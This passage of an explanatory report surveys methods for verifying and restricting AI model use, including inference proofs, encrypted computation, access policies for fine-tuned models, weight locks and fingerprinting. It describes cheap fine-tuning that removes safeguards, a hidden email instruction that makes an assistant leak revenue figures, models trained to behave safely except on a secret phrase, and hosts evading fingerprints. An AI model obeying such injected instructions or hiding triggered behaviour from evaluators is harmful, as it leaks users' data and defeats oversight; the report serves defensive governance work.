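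That checker needs to see the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a matrix product to a claim about one random weighted sum of the weights. The prover then shows that this sum agrees with the commitment. The prover derives each random challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can produce the proof alone but can't choose convenient challenges. For steps that aren't multiplications, such as rounding, it proves that each result appears in a table of correct results.

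Provers can also divide the work by layer. In *NanoZK* (2026), the operator publishes a hash of the values that pass from each layer to the next. Separate machines can then prove all the layers at the same time, and the verifier checks that each layer's input matches the previous layer's output.

The main complication is that proofs need exact whole numbers, while models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. The rounding depends on the order of additions, which can vary with hardware and with how many requests the operator is serving. Solberg therefore converts the model into an integer version with fixed rounding rules and proves that the answers came from that version.

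The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and within 1.7 points on a maths test. Small differences add up over a long answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies from another model matched its integer version's first choice at every token. An operator that wants to prove its answers this way must therefore serve the integer version, and auditors should test that version too.

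### Proofs for large models

*zkGPT*, a 2025 paper by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved inference for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. According to Solberg, the proof took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. An earlier system, zkLLM, proved inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick. This open-weight model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar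 qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve and Sable make different compromises.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | By default one token, the model's top choice after a given text | Every token of the reply, random sampling and the stopping point |
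| Are the weights hidden? | Yes, but not the architecture | No |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core, for 4,096 tokens |

FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but its test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. Solberg points out that a reply still passes if the operator cuts it short. Sable prevents this, but each of its proofs reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models and auditors who are allowed to see the weights.

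FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to Llama 4 Maverick. The commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the operator has to commit again. Other methods can take much longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, which would be more than 34 hours for a trillion.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. It also proposes using them to confirm that evaluators tested the model the public gets, and to show regulators that a company serves only approved models. The release is a research prototype. Anthropic has machine-checked proofs that the protocol is secure, but these don't cover the prover or the fast verifier. The time it takes to generate an inference proof might also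 leak information about the weights.

### Checking a sample

FlashProve needs roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as a standard program takes to process the same text, so few operators could afford to prove every answer. They could instead commit to every request and answer, and prove only a random sample. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the GPU time. If an operator cheats on *m* requests and each has a probability *q* of being in the sample, the chance of catching it at least once is

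1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With *q* = 0.1%, an operator that uses a cheaper model to answer 5,000 requests is caught with probability 99.3%. One that gives a single forbidden answer is caught with probability 0.1%. Sampling therefore works well against abuse 3 (running a different model), because the operator has to do it often to save money. It works badly against abuse 2 (allowing a forbidden request), because a single answer can cause the harm. Someone other than the operator must choose the sample, and only after the operator has committed.

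The operator can also prove only a sample of the steps within one answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) does this for models running in ordinary floating-point arithmetic by allowing a small rounding error in each sampled step. The strictest version draws 105 samples from each of three pools. If half the steps in a pool are wrong, all 105 samples miss them with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>. An operator that tries 2<sup>64</sup> times to find a set of samples that misses the wrong steps succeeds with probability at most 2<sup>−41</sup>.

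But at this setting an operator could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song's prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof with 153 samples for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song hasn't yet shown that this version hides everything it should. Sampling steps is unsuitable for the policy decision, where one wrong comparison can admit the wrong person, but that decision is small enough to prove in full.

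Simpler spot checks take almost no extra computing. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate numbers behind an answer and reveals a few on request. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. But the operator must also reveal some weights, and a check can miss errors in the numbers that aren't revealed. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds 0.97% to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model for the operator and 0.12% for the verifier.

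A checker with its own copy of the weights can compare fingerprints of the model's intermediate numbers. *TOPLOC* needs 258 bytes per 32 tokens and detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. Activation-DiFR, listed by the research programme MATS, detects weights stored at 4-bit precision almost perfectly from two output tokens. Like *API-TAIL*, these methods are no use to customers of a closed model, but an auditor with a copy of the weights in a secure building could use them.

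### Public logs

Spot checks need a record that the operator can't rewrite. Certificate Transparency, which was prompted by the DigiNotar break-in, keeps such a record of website certificates in public append-only logs. Several major browsers now reject certificates that come without evidence of being logged. If somebody issues a false certificate for a bank, the bank can find it in the log.

An operator could log access decisions in the same way. For each request it would add an entry containing *C<sub>W</sub>*, *C<sub>P</sub>* and a commitment to the prompt, the answer and the decision. Every minute it would arrange all the entries in a hash tree and publish the top hash. A requester with a signed receipt could demand the 30 or so hashes that show their entry is in the tree. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, so the operator can't delete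 old ones unnoticed.

The operator might still show one log to the regulator and another to customers. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing each top hash after checking that it extends the last one they signed. A blockchain can serve the same purpose.

A public log makes the record harder to falsify afterwards (abuse 6), but it doesn't stop the operator from breaking a rule. It also depends on somebody noticing a missing entry. An auditor will complain if their request is missing, but an excluded customer who got a forbidden answer has good reason to keep quiet.

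### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine combine an encrypted 5 and an encrypted 7 into an encrypted 12 or an encrypted 35 without learning any of these numbers. Most modern schemes rely on learning with errors, the lattice problem that also underlies quantum-resistant attribute-based encryption. In a simple version, the secret key is a list of numbers *s*, and the encryption of a message *m* is a pair (*a*, *b*) with

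*b* = ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ + Δ*m* + *ε* (mod *q*).

Here *a* is a random list, ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, Δ is a large fixed number and *ε* is a small random error. The key holder subtracts ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ and rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ, which removes the error and leaves *m*.

Adding two encrypted numbers adds their messages and their errors. Multiplying them makes the error grow much faster, and once the error exceeds Δ/2, the result decrypts incorrectly. The machine must therefore refresh the encrypted numbers periodically, which is slow. In many schemes, it must also replace steps such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, with approximations that use only addition and multiplication.

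The protection depends on who encrypts what. If the customer encrypts the prompt and the operator keeps readable weights, the operator can't read the prompt (abuse 4) but can still copy the model (abuse 5). If the developer encrypts the weights too, the operator can't use a copy of the model or read the answers it computes, so someone with the key has to decrypt each answer.

That gives the key holder control over every request. If the five approvers for model M held shares of the key, at least three would have to agree before anyone could read an answer, and they could apply the policy each time. The operator could not serve a forbidden request on its own, but it could still run the wrong model, so the approvers would also need a proof of the computation.

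The obstacle is speed. *THOR* (Moon et al., 2024) took about 10 minutes on one GPU to process 128 encrypted tokens with BERT-base, a 0.1-billion-parameter model that doesn't generate text. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, calls such methods computationally demanding but scalable, and warns that someone who can measure a chip's physical emissions might extract a model's weights while the chip computes on encrypted user data.

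### Splitting the weights between operators

Secure multiparty computation divides a model between two or more operators, none of whom can read it alone. The simplest method uses additive shares. To share the number 3 modulo 100, the developer gives a random number, say 81, to one operator and 22 to the other. Each share alone is a random number, but together they add up to 103, which is 3 modulo 100.

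The following example splits a linear layer with four weights and applies it to the input (5, 7).

```
                  Original     Operator 1    Operator 2

Weights            2   3        40  81        62  22
                   1   4        66   9        35  95

Weights × (5, 7)   31, 33       67, 93        64, 40
```

Each operator multiplies its share by the input and keeps the last two digits. The results add up to 131 and 133, whose last two digits, 31 and 33, are the correct output.

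Here both operators know the input *x*. Revealing the input to every layer of a model would be unsafe, because an operator that saw enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could work out the layer's weights. The operators therefore hold shares of *x*, as they do of the weights. The product then includes terms that multiply one operator's share of the weights by the other's share of the input, and neither operator can compute those terms alone.

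Donald Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. A helper, or the operators jointly, prepare a random matrix *A*, a random vector *b* and their product *c* = *Ab*, and each operator gets a share of all three. The operators then reveal to each other *D* = *W* − *A* and *e* = *x* − *b*, which look random because *A* and *b* are. Since *W* = *A* + *D* and *x* = *b* + *e*,

*Wx* = *c* + *Ae* + *Db* + *De*.

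Operator *i* computes *c<sub>i</sub>* + *A<sub>i</sub>e* + *Db<sub>i</sub>* from its own shares, and one operator also adds *De*. The results are shares of *Wx*, which the operators can pass to the next layer.

The linear layers need little communication. The operators reveal *D* once per model, and for a layer with 10,000 inputs of 8 bytes each, *e* takes up 80 kilobytes per token. Steps such as comparing two numbers take many more exchanges. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that communication makes up a large part of the overhead. For instance, if a model has 100 layers with 20 exchanges each, and each exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the operators spend 20 seconds per token waiting for messages, on top of any computation.

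In 2023, Dong and colleagues' *PUMA* ran LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, across three servers. For an eight-token prompt, it took around five minutes per token and roughly 2 gigabytes of traffic. Faster systems have probably appeared since, but the gap to frontier models is very large.

Splitting the weights between two operators is useful for access control because each operator can apply the policy itself, and if either refuses a request, nobody gets an answer. But if the operators collude, they can add their shares and recover the weights, so they need to be as independent as the approvers on a panel. The basic method also assumes that both follow the procedure, since either could spoil an answer by altering its share.

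Some newer designs use masking only for the most sensitive data. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps the customer's data in an enclave and leaves the weights *W* on the operator's ordinary GPUs. The enclave adds a random mask *M* to the intermediate values *E* before sending them out, then subtracts *MW* from the returned (*E* + *M*)*W* to get *EW*. It obtains *MW* without seeing *W* by combining products that the operator computed in advance. In tests, this reduced an attacker's success at reconstructing tokens from over 97.5% to 1.34%.

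However, the operator knows the smaller set of vectors from which the enclave builds every mask. It can therefore calculate some combinations of the hidden values that no mask affects, so a stronger attack may be possible. The design also assumes an honest but curious operator and does not hide the weights from it. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) likewise protects customers' prompts, for models whose weights are already public.

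### What each method costs

The figures below come from different models and machines, so they show only rough proportions.

| Method | Tested on | Time | Extra data | Hidden from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | Qwen2.5-32B, one GPU, one request | 40 ms per token | None | Nothing |
| Enclave | Several large models | From about 1% slower to more than twice as slow | An attestation | Weights and prompts |
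| Spot check (*TensorCommitments*) | LLaMA2-13B | 1% more for the operator | 880 bytes per answer | Nothing |
| Full proof (Sable) | Qwen2.5-32B | 23 ms per token, 41 to 50 times the ordinary computation | 141 MB per 4,096 tokens | Nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Llama 4 Maverick | 9 ms per token, 70 to 95 times the ordinary GPU time | 19 MB per 1,024 tokens | Nothing |
| Multiparty computation (*PUMA*, 2023) | LLaMA-7B, three servers | About 5 minutes per token | About 2 GB per token | Weights and prompts, unless operators collude |
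| Homomorphic encryption (*THOR*, 2024) | BERT-base | About 5 seconds per input token | Encrypted input and output | Prompts |

The two proof systems look faster than ordinary inference because they process a whole text at once, as a model does when it reads a prompt. When a model writes, it must produce tokens one at a time because each depends on the one before. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 US cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A bank might pay that for an important decision, but a chat service could not afford it for every message.

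### Requests without a proof

A proof covers only the request for which the operator made it. An operator can produce valid proofs for a million answers and still give an excluded customer a forbidden answer without a proof. Checking the million proofs would not reveal it. Proving every logged request does not help either, because the operator can leave the forbidden request out of the log.

Song states that a proof shows that the operator has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine did the work. The operator could produce the answer on one machine and the proof on another, months later. So proofs can reveal the use of a different model (abuse 3) and show that a particular decision followed the policy, but they can't rule out abuse 2 or abuse 5. An operator with readable weights, whether from a second copy or because it serves the model from them, can use them without leaving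 any evidence.

Customers can close part of this gap by refusing answers that come without a proof. A hospital or a bank might do so to know which model it is using, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack will accept answers without one.

### Accounting for all computation

To show that no hidden requests exist, an operator would have to account for everything its chips do. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines how a monitored data centre could do this with existing AI hardware. Guards and inspectors make sure devices are correctly installed and wired. Small, simple components that both sides can trust hash the data, and separate machines repeat some of the computations to check them against what the operator declared. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

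Readers of Naci's LessWrong post on the proposal asked whether this would rule out training a model across several data centres, since data leaving one building could go to unmonitored chips. One suggested that inspectors could match the hashes of data leaving one site with those of data arriving at another. That requires monitoring both sites, and it doesn't reveal undeclared data centres.

Hidden inference is also harder to find than hidden training, because it can take very few chips, while training a frontier model occupies thousands for weeks. In Solberg's measurements, one GPU running an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B produced about 366 tokens per second while serving 32 users at once, or over 30 million a day. A frontier model needs more GPUs per copy, but the 100 GPUs (1% of 10,000) in Gloria Z's example could still serve many excluded customers.

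*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 10 September 2026) assesses twenty ways of governing AI models in use and rates how close each one is to deployment.

| Mechanism | Rating | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens for each request | Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology |
| Attested inference in enclaves | Near-term | Roughly 2 to 3 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Requires R&D | Roughly 5 to 10 years |
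| Measuring power and cost per inference | Speculative | No working implementation |

Token counts are ready to use because providers already rely on them for billing. But the provider does the counting, so an operator can hide a request by leaving it out. Services that track where requests go have a similar weakness, because they record the region the provider routed a request to, not the machine that answered it. Ansari therefore treats readiness and resistance to cheating as separate questions. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms use technology already in production, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

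Ansari described proofs as working only for small models, but FlashProve, which appeared less than two months later, handles models with 400 billion parameters. Its overhead and 1,024-token limit still rule out routine use. Faster proofs also wouldn't change Ansari's finding about a capable state, because such a state could run the model without producing proofs.

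## Fine-tuning a model and handing over its weights

A customer who fine-tunes a model on the operator's machines changes how it behaves, but the operator still holds the weights and can refuse later requests. Once the customer has readable weights, they can run and retrain the model without anyone's permission. Researchers have proposed several ways to hand over a model and still restrict its use, or at least identify who misused it.

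### Rules for the data, the base weights and the adapter

Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights, called the base weights, unchanged. In a common method called LoRA, training produces an adapter, a small set of added weights. For a large matrix *W* in the model, the adapter contains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and the tuned model uses

*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* is a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix and *B* has 16 columns, the adapter has 320,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in *W*. An operator can therefore keep one copy of the base weights for all its customers and apply the right adapter for each request.

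The customer's data, the base weights and the adapter each need a rule. The operator may use the data for this one job and must then delete it, as rule 3 of the worked policy requires. The customer may train an adapter on the base weights but may never read those weights. The policy must specify who may use the adapter and whether the customer may download it. A downloaded adapter is of little use without the base weights, but it retains some of what the model learned from the data, so it needs at least as much protection as the data.

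A dishonest operator could read the training data (abuse 4) or attach one customer's adapter to another customer's requests (abuse 2). To prevent both, the developer can require that training and the choice of adapter take place inside an enclave.

An adapter can also remove abilities from a model. *Locket* (2025) describes a service that attaches adapters to block premium features for unauthorised clients. The adapters replace secret passwords, which clients could share. This doesn't restrain the operator, who can leave the adapter off.

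### Who may use a model tuned on restricted documents

Companies often want to tune a model on internal documents that only some employees may read. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that the tuned model inherit the restrictions on those documents, so that a person may use the model only if they may read every document in its training data.

The rule is strict because a model can reveal a confidential pay policy in its own words. A filter can look for account numbers in the answers, but it can't determine which document an answer came from. Differential privacy, a training method, formally guarantees a limit on the influence of any single record. But information about a pay policy may be spread over many related documents, and the researchers argue that protecting all of them this way would make the model too inaccurate to use.

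If *M′* is the tuned model and *D* the set of training documents, the rule is

users(*M′*) = users(*M*) ∩ ⋂<sub>*d*∈*D*</sub> readers(*d*).

Bhatt and colleagues assume that the base model is public, so users(*M*) includes everyone. For a restricted frontier model, users(*M*) includes only the people allowed to use the base model.

Suppose a company has 400 engineering documents and 300 personnel documents. Alice may read both sets, Bob only the engineering documents, and Charlie only the personnel documents.

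| Training data | Who may use the tuned model | User–document pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering documents | Alice and Bob | 2 × 400 = 800 |
| Personnel documents | Alice and Charlie | 2 × 300 = 600 |
| Both sets | Alice | 1 × 700 = 700 |

A model tuned on every document covers the most material, but only Alice can use it. One way to balance the material covered against the number of users is to choose the model with the most user–document pairs, which here is the engineering model. In a large company, finding the best combination is computationally hard (NP-complete), so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each access list the company already has, they collect the documents that everyone on it may read, then add any other user who may read all of those documents. They keep the result with the most pairs. This tends to work well because a few access lists usually cover most of a company's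 documents. Microsoft, where the researchers work, uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning.

The same principle applies to documents an assistant looks up while answering, but it must then cover everyone who will read the answer. In the researchers' example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction telling her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. The assistant finds $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it. Under the proposed rule, the assistant could use only documents that both Alice and Bob may read, unless Alice explicitly agreed to share more. If the assistant ran on a fine-tuned model, Bob would also need permission to read that model's training documents.

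If Charlie loses access to one personnel document after training, the company must either take the model away from Charlie or retrain it without that document. Bhatt and colleagues leave such changes, and mistakes in the access lists, to future work.

### Testing the model again after tuning

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safeguards with ten specially written examples. This cost less than 20 US cents through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and on Llama-2, which anyone could download. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute also found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes.

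The damage can also be accidental, because models tend to lose some earlier behaviour as they learn something new. Screening the customer's dataset, as rule 3 does, is therefore not enough, and the operator or an outside evaluator also has to test the fine-tuned model.

Rules based on the amount of computing used would miss most of these cases. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes far too little computing to qualify as significant.

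An access policy can instead make release depend on a fresh evaluation. The tuned model is a new object, so it gets its own policy:

```
POLICY model_M_tuned              combine by deny-unless-permit

  RULE 1  PERMIT query
    IF   requester may read every training document
    AND  output.category = general
    AND  evaluation.model_hash = hash(base weights, adapter)
    AND  evaluation.result = passed
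    AND  evaluation.expiry >= today

  RULE 2  PERMIT query, inspect
    IF   requester may read every training document
    AND  requester.accreditation_tier >= model.tier
    AND  accreditation.expiry >= today
```

A newly tuned model has not been evaluated, so only an accredited evaluator can use it. If it passes, the evaluator signs a credential containing the hash of the base weights and the adapter, and ordinary users can then send queries. Any further training changes the hash, so the policy blocks ordinary users again until the new version passes an evaluation. A customer who tunes every week would need automated tests for most versions.

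The inheritance principle also applies to the evaluator. An evaluator who may not read the training documents could instead run a fixed set of tests inside an enclave that returns only the scores.

To prevent the operator from bypassing the evaluation, the developer should keep the adapter encrypted, and the key server should release the adapter's key for general use only after receiving the signed evaluation.

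A model can pass a safety evaluation and still be unsafe, because a customer can train it to behave safely unless the prompt contains a secret phrase that an evaluator is unlikely to guess. Evaluators should therefore check the training data as well as the model's answers, though a customer can disguise the examples that teach this behavior.

### Running the weights only in the recipient's enclave

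When the operator hands over the weights, an enclave on the recipient's machine gives the strongest protection. The recipient never has a readable copy of the weights, so they can't retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

Phones and other small devices have too little protected memory to hold a language model. ARM's TrustZone, a common enclave technology for these devices, gives programs around 10 megabytes of protected memory, according to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Even a small language model takes up hundreds of times as much.

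Some designs, two of which Gomes describes, therefore put only part of the work in the enclave. DistilLock, by Mohanty and colleagues, lets a customer train their own small model on a device, using a developer's larger model as the teacher. The customer can do this without revealing their data to the developer or seeing the teacher's weights. The enclave handles authorisation, while the device's ordinary GPU does most of the arithmetic on a scrambled version of the teacher. The teacher's secrecy depends on the scrambling as well as the enclave.

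TBNet, by Liu and colleagues, splits a model into a protected branch and an unprotected one. Data flows only from the unprotected branch to the protected one, so the device's owner doesn't see what the protected layers compute. This reduces enclave memory use by a factor of up to 2.45, which helps with small models but would not fit a frontier model onto a phone.

### Tying useful answers to a permission

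Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, define what a model would have to do if its owner wanted to give everyone the file and still control each use. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". For a prompt *x*, the recipient sends the owner a value *h*(*x*), such as a hash. If the owner agrees to the request, it uses its secret key *k* to compute a permission

*p<sub>x</sub>* = *σ*(*h*(*x*), *k*)

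and returns it. The recipient then runs the model on *x* and *p<sub>x</sub>*. With a valid permission, the answer must be almost the same as the original model's. Without one, the answer must be much worse. The permission check may add only a little computing.

Even though the recipient can read and change the whole file, they must also be unable to extract a copy that works without permissions or to forge a permission for a new prompt.

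A program that checks the permission and then runs an ordinary model fails immediately, because the recipient can delete the check. The owner has to mix the check into the model's own arithmetic. In one example, Cheng and colleagues start from the function max(*x*, 0), which many neural networks apply to the numbers inside them, and replace it with

max(*x*, 1 − *v*)

where *v* is 1 if the permission is valid and 0 if it isn't. A valid permission leaves the function unchanged. Without one, every number below 1 becomes 1, which ruins the answer. But a recipient who finds this line can set *v* to 1 permanently. The owner can make the line harder to find by scrambling the program, but Cheng and colleagues rate the security of this approach as low because it relies on nobody understanding the code.

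They prove that indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough to build a secure version. Homomorphic encryption would also work, but they estimate that it often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as normal. Neither is usable for a large model yet, so an enclave is the practical option, though recipients then no longer have an open model.

### Holding back part of the weights as a key

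Wang and colleagues propose a lock called ADALOC that uses some of the model's own weights as the key. The owner ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights, sets the weights of the top 5% to zero and keeps the original values. Those neurons have a disproportionate effect on the output, so the locked model is useless until somebody restores them.

Earlier locks worked similarly but often failed after an update. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, including those outside the key, and can make the locked model work without the key. With ADALOC, the owner updates only the weights in the key. The other 95% stay the same, so the owner can distribute an update by sending authorised users a new key.

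The main test used ResNet-152, an image classifier. The researchers made the key for a version that recognised handwritten digits, then adapted the model to three other sets of pictures. The table shows how accurate each adapted model was without its key.

| Lock | Clothing, 10 classes | Objects, 10 classes | Objects, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.2% | 91.8% | 87.0% |
| NNSplitter | 90.3% | 93.4% | 86.2% |
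| CoreLocker | 81.7% | 80.1% | 76.3% |
| ADALOC | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 1% |

With the key, ADALOC scored 92.6%, 91.3% and 88.9%, close to ordinary fine-tuning's 93.1%, 94.3% and 87.4%. The gap was sometimes larger on language tasks. On a tweet sentiment test, one model scored 66.2% with ADALOC and 74.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers also simulated a thief who tried to repair the locked model by fine-tuning it on a fifth of the training data. The thief reached at most 28.3%, 26.6% and 6.1% on the three sets of pictures. These results come from classifiers, which are tiny compared with frontier models. Wang and colleagues haven't tested models that generate text, or attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key.

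ADALOC protects against someone who has the locked file but not the key. A licensed recipient who can read the key has the whole model, so the key has to stay in an enclave. For a one-terabyte model, the key would be 50 gigabytes, far too much for a phone. Ordinary encryption also protects better against theft because it hides all the weights, while ADALOC leaves 95% of them readable. ADALOC's advantages are smaller updates and less data to keep in the enclave.

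*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a different approach, which restructures a model so that it still runs well but takes more computing to fine-tune for any purpose. Attackers can't avoid the extra computing by choosing a different dataset, but harmless users need it too. If removing a model's safeguards costs 20 cents, even a hundredfold increase raises the cost to only $20.

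### Fingerprinting copies to trace a leak

Cheng and colleagues have built a more modest version, OML 1.0, which tries to make unauthorised use risky rather than prevent it. Before handing over a copy, the owner trains it to give particular answers to a set of secret questions. Each question-and-answer pair is a fingerprint. A customer could use the same technique to hide a secret phrase from an evaluator.

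*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) explains how the owner would use the fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit and asks a platform for a signed permission before answering each query. The platform is run by Sentient, where the authors work. Testers called provers pose as ordinary customers and ask the secret questions. If the host gives the secret answer without permission for that query, it loses its deposit.

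A host that gets permission for a fraction *α* of its queries escapes *n* such checks with probability *α<sup>n</sup>*. With 1,024 fingerprints, a host that gets permission for 98.6% of its queries escapes less than one time in a million. The owner needs many fingerprints because each works only once. After a violation is exposed, the host knows the question and can block it.

The owner also has to choose questions that look natural, or the host could filter them out. In tests on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, Cheng and colleagues added 1,024 natural-looking fingerprints with little loss of quality. They then fine-tuned fingerprinted models on 50,000 ordinary instructions, as a host might do to improve its service.

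| Fingerprints added | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still working after fine-tuning | 63 | 254 | 712 | 962 | 1,049 | 1,171 |

With the 712 survivors from the 1,024 case, the host in the earlier example would escape about one time in 23,000, which is still a strong deterrent.

Many hosts add their own instructions to each prompt, and this alone can disturb the fingerprints. In one version of Mistral-7B, only 47% of the fingerprints worked with such instructions. Training the fingerprints with sample instructions raised this to 98%, with no loss of quality. In another version, the same training raised the figure from 62% to between 94% and 99% but reduced quality.

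*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase et al., 2025) increased the number of fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B to 24,576 without a significant loss of quality. Its method, Perinucleus sampling, picks a sensible but unusual answer to each secret question. It excludes the model's most likely next words, which together account for 80% of the probability, and chooses at random from the three next most likely. The model needs less retraining to learn such an answer than a completely random one. When the researchers inserted 8,192 fingerprints, over 60% survived fine-tuning.

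An owner can trace a leak by putting different fingerprints in each recipient's copy. But recipients who work together can compare their copies and refuse any question on which the answers differ. The owner can counter this by putting each fingerprint in a random selection of copies, so that some fingerprints appear in every copy the group holds. Each time a suspect service gives a fingerprint's secret answer, every copy with that fingerprint gets a point, and the copy with the most points is the likely source. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding recipients, this method almost always identified one of the three when there were more than about 2,000 fingerprints in total, or roughly 500 per copy. Tracing a leak to a copy doesn't prove that its recipient leaked it, because someone may have stolen it.

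These tests mostly used hosts that fine-tuned for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host trying to evade them. Every fingerprint failed in eight of the schemes, including Perinucleus, and 94% and 65% failed in the other two. Fingerprints should therefore catch careless or uninformed hosts much more often than determined ones.

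Newer methods may do better. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) notes that many existing schemes depend on particular answers from the model, which retraining or a changed prompt can weaken. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, instead compare how two models carry out their computations. They report that their method, TrFP, still recognised related models after fine-tuning, merging with other models and attacks designed to defeat it. It requires no change to the model and stores less than 0.3 megabytes of data. Checking a model's computations presumably requires access to its internals, so TrFP would suit a leaked file found on a website better than a model running on somebody else's server.

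Fingerprints cannot reveal what a recipient does in private, because a prover has to query the model to check for them. A prover can query a public chat service, but not a model that a criminal group runs on its own hardware. OML 1.0 also reduces privacy somewhat, because hosts send each query to the platform.

The protections differ most in how they hold up against a recipient who can retrain the model.

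| Protection | Prevents or reveals misuse | If the recipient can retrain models |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Prevents | Holds while the hardware is secure, since there are no readable weights to retrain |
| Permission check hidden in the code | Prevents until somebody removes it | No proven protection |
| ADALOC | Prevents use without the key | Held up in tests on small classifiers, but fails once the recipient can read the key |
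| Weights that are hard to fine-tune | Makes some misuse more expensive | Fails against anyone willing to pay |
| Fingerprints | Reveals | Many survive ordinary fine-tuning, but a determined host can evade most schemes |

### Imitating a model from its answers

Someone can build an imitation of a model by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers and training another model to respond in the same way. This process, called distillation, requires no access to the weights, so encryption and enclaves don't stop it. DistilLock is even designed to give its customers a model trained to imitate the original.

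Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. They also give a formula for how many answers are enough. An imitator succeeds with probability at least 1 − *δ* if the number of answers is at least

*N* = *C* · (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*<sup>2</sup>

where *ε* is the average squared error that the imitator will accept, *d* measures the complexity of the family of models it chooses from, and *C* is a constant. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many answers. The formula assumes that the original belongs to the same family and that the imitator finds the best fit to its data. The proof gives no value for *C*, so it can't say how many answers would be enough to imitate a particular frontier model. Someone who wants only one ability, such as writing exploit code, would presumably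 need fewer.

To prevent imitation, an owner has to limit how many answers it gives. An access policy can cap each requester's total, but several requesters can pool their answers. A company with thousands of employees may also collect millions of answers in ordinary use.

Price is another possible barrier. Cheng and colleagues calculate the cost of an imitation as the price per answer times the number of answers, plus the cost of training. At one cent each, for example, 10 million answers would cost $100,000. This might deter a hobbyist, but not a company that wants to compete with a frontier developer.

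### The dispute over open weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these protections then matter little. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting such releases can push AI use to places where nobody supervises it.

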